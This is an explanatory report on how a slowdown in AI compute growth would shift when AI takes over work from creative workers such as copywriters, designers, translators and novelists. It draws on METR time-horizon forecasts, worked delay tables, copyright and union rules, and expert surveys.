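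Broader studies sometimes find no overall harm. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) finds that earnings rose in the occupations most exposed to language models, and that AI affected wages more than employment. Earnings probably rose because workers produced more with AI's help, which made them more valuable to employers. Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost* (2026) finds that when AI makes workers more productive, lower costs can increase demand enough to create jobs, but it estimates that these gains offset only part of the losses elsewhere.

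These results are compatible with large losses among writers and translators. In an exposed group of 100 equally paid people, if pay rises by 4 per cent for 95 of them and falls by 40 per cent for the other five, the group's average pay still rises by 1.8 per cent. The new work may also go to people other than those who lost work. Chin and colleagues cite research showing that freelancers whose work AI threatens try to move into other fields and bid for more valuable contracts, but that skills specific to their old field can hold them back. For example, a copywriter who loses half of their blog work and bids for video work instead is competing with people who have edited video for years.

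## How a hardware slowdown would change the timeline for creative workers

A hardware slowdown could delay creative workers' further losses by more than a decade, or not at all. The delay depends mostly on when the slowdown starts and whether progress in methods slows too.

### A forecast that ties progress to compute

In November 2025, Whitfill and colleagues put dates on a slowdown by forecasting METR's time horizon for software tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon comes from a fitted curve relating a model's chance of success to the time a task takes a human expert. The 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50 per cent chance of success. The 80 per cent horizon is defined the same way and is shorter.

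The forecast rests on two equations. In the first, the horizon Y depends on training compute C and a multiplier A for better methods:

Y = F(A × C)

The second describes how methods improve, where E is the compute that researchers use for experiments:

dA/dt is proportional to A^(1−β) × E^λ

The constant λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If E grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows at λ/β times that rate, so methods improve more slowly whenever compute grows more slowly. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon and compute both grew exponentially at steady rates. Whitfill and colleagues derive from this that the two growth rates are proportional, so halving compute's growth rate would also halve the horizon's.

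If compute grows fivefold a year, halving its logarithmic growth rate leaves it growing about 2.2-fold a year, because 2.2 × 2.2 is about 5. A horizon that doubled every seven months would then double every 14 months.

The second equation leaves out researchers' labour, which is the model's most disputed assumption. When Whitfill and colleagues added OpenAI's human staff, growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth cut the horizon's growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50. The difference is small, but the calculation does not allow for AI systems doing a large share of the research.

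The researchers tested the link between compute and the horizon by comparing models of different sizes within two open-weight families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, where methods were nearly constant within each family. Ten times more training compute went with a horizon about 2.8 times as long, and the relationship was similar in both families. But it flattened slightly for the largest models, and the researchers don't consider two families decisive evidence.

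The estimate of future compute uses OpenAI's spending projections from 2025, in which growth slows from about 2028. The table shows how much later some milestones would arrive under these projections than if the old trend had continued.

| Software milestone | Delay |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years |
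| One-week tasks, 50% success, if each increase in compute lengthens the horizon by less than the last | 7 years |

Harder milestones slip further because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. Suppose the horizon doubles every seven months until the end of 2028 and every 14 months after that. Milestones that models reach before the end of 2028 aren't delayed. A milestone that is still two doublings away at the end of 2028 arrives 14 months late, and one that is six doublings away arrives three and a half years late.

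### Progress since the forecast

The seven-month trend was already out of date by early 2026. In January, Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest 50 per cent horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, up from five for a model released two and a half months earlier. The 12-hour estimate was very rough, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long.

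*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the new version of the test that METR published on 20 November. Models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

A working week is about a quarter of a working month, so a one-week horizon comes two doublings before a one-month horizon. On the old trend, models would have reached one month in 2029 and therefore one week in late 2027 or 2028. They reached one week at least a year earlier than that. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach one month around the middle of 2027, before the projected slowdown in compute begins.

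These results show that the horizon can grow faster without compute growing faster. By the proportional rule, such a short doubling time would require compute to grow about 23-fold a year, but the usual estimate is still fivefold. The results don't test the forecast's central claim, because compute growth hasn't slowed yet. If the recent gains from reinforcement learning were partly a one-time catch-up, the horizon could return to a slower trend even while compute keeps growing.

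The exact horizon matters less than the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but at the current pace that is only about four months of progress.

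The gap between test tasks and real work is larger. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's test with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At 80 per cent success, the test-based horizon was 33 times as long as the one inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so real work would lag the test by 18 months at the current pace, or by three years at the old one. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the test-based estimates predicted, so the lag may be increasing.

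Some of METR's new tasks require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Planning an advertising campaign is more like designing an evaluation than repairing a program, so the dates forecast for software tasks are probably too early for creative work that depends on judgement.

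### Worked delays for a thousandfold improvement

To see how different slowdowns would change when AI can do a particular job, suppose the job needs 1,000 times more effective compute than today's best models used. The number is illustrative, since nobody knows how much effective compute a good novel takes. By the Chinchilla formula, that increase would cut the reducible loss by about two-thirds.

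If compute grows c-fold a year and methods improve a-fold, the wait in years is:

ln(1,000) / ln(c × a)

The first row of the table uses the recent rates, and the other rows assume that a slowdown starts immediately.

| Scenario | Growth of compute per year | Improvement in methods per year | Wait | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent pace | 5-fold | 3-fold | 2.6 years | mid-2029 |
| Training runs stop getting longer | 3.6-fold | 3-fold | 2.9 years | late 2029 |
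| Spending stops growing | 1.4-fold | 3-fold | 4.8 years | autumn 2031 |
| Compute stops growing | none | 3-fold | 6.3 years | early 2033 |
| Spending stops growing and methods slow down | 1.4-fold | 1.5-fold | 9.3 years | spring 2036 |
| Spending stops growing and methods slow in proportion to compute | 1.4-fold | 1.26-fold | 12.2 years | early 2039 |

An older estimate has compute growing fourfold a year, which would make the first wait 2.8 years, so the exact rate hardly matters. How fast methods improve matters much more. If methods keep improving threefold a year, a complete halt in compute growth delays the job by less than four years, but a partial slowdown in both compute growth and methods delays it by almost seven. Under the rule from Whitfill and colleagues, used in the last row, the delay is nearly ten years.

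An immediate slowdown is unlikely, because developers have already ordered the chips and started the buildings for the next year or two.

If the recent pace continues until December 2028 and spending then stops growing, effective compute rises 225-fold in the first two years, leaving only a 4.4-fold increase to go.

| Effective compute the job needs | Wait at the recent pace | Delay if methods keep improving 3-fold a year | Delay if methods slow in proportion to compute |
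|---|---|---|---|
| Already reached | none | none | none |
| 10 times more | 10 months | none | none |
| 1,000 times more | 2.6 years | 6 months | 2 years |
| 1,000,000 times more | 5.1 years | 2.7 years | 12 years |

A slowdown in 2029 would therefore not protect a translator or illustrator whose work a model could do with only ten times more effective compute, but it might delay automation by most of a career for someone whose work would require a millionfold increase. Both tables are based on the assumption that a model with enough effective compute will eventually be able to do the job, which may be false for work that depends on an unusual idea or a personal voice.

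### Routine commissions

Product descriptions, simple blog posts, stock pictures and background music mostly belong in the "already reached" row. Their timeline now depends on how fast buyers adopt existing tools, and adoption can continue for years after models stop improving.

Suppose 40 per cent of small online shops have already replaced their copywriter with AI, and a quarter of the remaining shops do so each year. After three years, about 75 per cent will have switched, and copywriters will have lost more than half of their remaining clients, even if no new model comes out.

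Better tools make switching easier. An employee may spend several minutes checking an AI product description against the supplier's catalogue, and that time costs far more than the computation. If ordinary software does this check automatically, the AI text becomes cheaper to use even though the model is the same. Once a shop's website software has a button that writes the description, the shop no longer needs an employee who knows how to write prompts.

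The people who still do this work could even be worse off if a financial crash caused the slowdown. Clients would cut their marketing budgets, and cheap AI text would look more attractive. A glut of unused chips could also lower the price of running existing models for a while.

### Professional work to a client's brief

A hardware slowdown could make the most difference in design, animation, audio production and commercial translation, because models can do only part of the work. The best agent now succeeds on 41.3 per cent of the projects on the Remote Labor Index.

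Falling prices can spread that partial ability. Suppose a client normally pays a designer $200, the median price on the index, but can try an agent first and hire the designer only if it fails. If an attempt costs $150, the most that the index's July test allowed for any model, trying the agent first costs an average of $267:

$150 + 0.587 × $200 = $267

The client is better off hiring the designer immediately. Trying the agent first saves money only if an attempt costs less than about $83, before counting the client's time to check the result.

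If prices fell fivefold, the low end of the recent yearly rate, an attempt would cost $30 and the average cost would drop to $147, so the client would try the agent first. The designer would lose 41 per cent of these projects even if the agent had not improved. A broad slowdown in research would make prices fall more slowly. But if chips alone kept improving at their recent 49 per cent a year, an attempt would cost $68 after two years, still low enough for the client to switch.

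A hardware slowdown would protect designers more on the 59 per cent of projects that agents still fail than on the rest. Fixing some of these failures may take little more than better 3D software or a model trained to inspect its own work, and a slowdown would hardly delay either. Other failures depend on taste or on understanding what a client meant but did not write down. METR's results suggest that models are improving more slowly at this kind of judgement. If acquiring it takes a thousandfold or millionfold increase in effective compute, when a slowdown starts matters a great deal to a designer who is now 35.

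### Work valued for its author

People buy some work partly because of who made it. A fan wants the next album by a particular singer, and a reader of literary memoir wants to know that the events happened to the writer. More compute can produce a better imitation, but the singer or memoirist still won't have made it.

Readers' attachment to particular authors protects fewer people than it might seem to. Someone who reads three romances a week may care more about the plot and the price than the author. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* cites magazine investigations of AI-generated knockoffs on Amazon and a February 2026 New York Times article about romance novels and Claude. Such books compete directly with the work of little-known novelists in popular genres, but they compete with famous novelists mainly for attention.

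A hardware slowdown would do little for well-known authors, whose readers are already loyal. It would help beginners more, because most authors write for years before anyone looks for their name. If AI takes the routine work that supports them during those years, fewer of them will produce work that people value because of who wrote it.

### Barriers that more compute does not remove

Copyright law can restrict both training models and selling what they produce. In June 2025, the American judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic could legally train models on books it had bought but not keep a library of pirated copies. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. The total is a large sum for authors, but only 3 per cent of what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026.

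In the same week, another judge, Vince Chhabria, ruled in Meta's favour because the authors who sued it had offered little evidence of lost sales. He added that in many cases, training that floods the market with competing works would be illegal. The two rulings don't bind other judges. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled that OpenAI had infringed the copyright in German song lyrics, so the answer also varies by country.

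Copyright is a separate obstacle. American law gives no copyright to a work made entirely by a machine, and in March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge to that rule. If a publisher issued a novel made this way, anyone could legally copy it. A film studio that earns its money from exclusive rights therefore has a good reason to keep human writers involved. The rule matters much less to a shop that needs 500 product descriptions, because it loses little if a rival copies them.

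Union contracts protect some creative employees. The Writers Guild of America's 2023 contract barred Hollywood studios from using AI text to reduce a writer's credit or pay, and from forcing writers to use AI. The actors' union won rules on consent and pay for digital copies of performers. Both contracts had three-year terms that ended in mid-2026. The unions have to defend these protections at each renewal, and the studios have better AI tools each time. Most freelance illustrators and translators have no such contract, and American competition law generally prevents self-employed people from bargaining together over fees.

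Disclosure rules could help people who prefer human work to find it. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to mark AI-generated material in a form that software can detect. Its transparency duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Act's requirement to label text for readers covers only text that informs the public on matters of public interest, and a publisher is exempt if a person has reviewed the text and takes editorial responsibility. A publisher can therefore sell an AI novel without telling readers. Amazon requires self-published authors to tell it about AI-generated text, but it doesn't tell customers.

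Audience preference is hard to measure without labels showing who or what made a work. Readers who preferred the writing of models trained on a single author's books were judging only the text, while bookshop customers also see the name on the cover. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* also cites research finding that a bias against AI art can raise people's opinion of human creativity. AI competition could therefore increase the value of work that buyers know a person made, even as it lowers prices for other work.

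None of these barriers depends on chips, and each could outlast a slowdown or disappear before one begins. They most protect writers and performers with famous names, strong unions or valuable rights, and they give freelance copywriters almost no protection.

### Survey dates for a best-seller and a hit song

Between 2016 and 2023, AI researchers' estimates of when AI will write a best-selling book moved about two decades earlier. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), based on a 2016 survey, the median estimate for a novel or story good enough for the New York Times best-seller list was 33 years, or about 2049. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) gives 2059 for the same survey and reports that the date had moved to 2034 by 2019. In October 2023, the largest survey so far put the date at about 2030, according to AI Impacts, which ran it.

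The estimates for music changed less. Respondents to the 2016 survey expected AI to produce a song good enough for the American Top 40 in 11.4 years, or about 2027. Respondents to the 2023 survey gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI could make a song that experienced listeners couldn't distinguish from a new one by a particular star. In November 2025, an AI-generated song topped Billboard's chart for country downloads, but topping that chart is much easier than reaching the Top 40 because so few people still buy downloads.

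In the 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers when tasks would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-funded developers could do them within a year if it chose to. A book could pass that test without being published, but actually reaching the best-seller list also depends on publicity and the author's reputation.

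The answers depended heavily on the wording. The researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but the same odds that every occupation would be fully automated by 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, the 69-year gap is hard to justify. When asked which occupation would be among the last to be automated, 39 people named one in arts, design, entertainment, sport or media, the fifth most common category.

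They also underestimated progress in mathematics. They estimated that solving a long-standing open problem would take 27 years, but models had solved several within three. This is weak evidence that their dates for novels are also too late, because a computer can check a proof but can't check a novel in the same way.

The survey by Grace and colleagues also asked respondents to imagine that each of five causes of progress had been half as strong over the previous decade. On average, they thought a smaller fall in the cost of computing would have slowed AI the most. The differences between the causes were modest, so most respondents evidently did not think progress depended on cheap computing alone.

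### Two forecasts from 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a much stricter test than a single best-seller. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, asked when AI would outperform 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of their economically useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert thought there was an 80 per cent chance that most panel members would agree this had happened before 2100. Assuming it does happen, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance that it happens by 2039. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, said 2047.

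Combining the experts' two answers gives a chance of about 20 per cent by 2039 and 40 per cent by 2050. The threat to creative workers could arrive earlier, because the definition requires AI to beat most professionals in every such occupation. If AI fell short in just one of them, the date could come decades after AI had taken most illustration work.

The panel also underestimated progress on software. In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the median expert expected the best 80 per cent horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR measured a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The experts' median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030, but if the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach eight hours about five months after METR's measurement.

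At the other extreme, forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 10 November 2026). They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their biggest reason is METR's assessment of Anthropic.

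The group's forecasts have changed a lot. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75. Before accounting for AI's help with research, they expected progress to slow because training compute and staff would grow more slowly. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved one member's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Frequent updates are reasonable when evidence arrives this quickly, but a date that shifts by more than a year within months is a poor basis for choosing a career.

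The effect of a hardware slowdown depends on which of the two forecasts is closer to right. If AI can do all white-collar work before 2028, a slowdown in 2029 would come too late to help anyone. If the panel's experts are right, most of the progress is still to come, and a slowdown could delay it by many years. Naam's evidence from inside OpenAI and Google makes a date before 2028 hard to accept for creative work that depends on judgement. The panel's date of 2050 also looks late, at least for commercial design and translation, because AI quickly exceeded the same experts' expectations for software.
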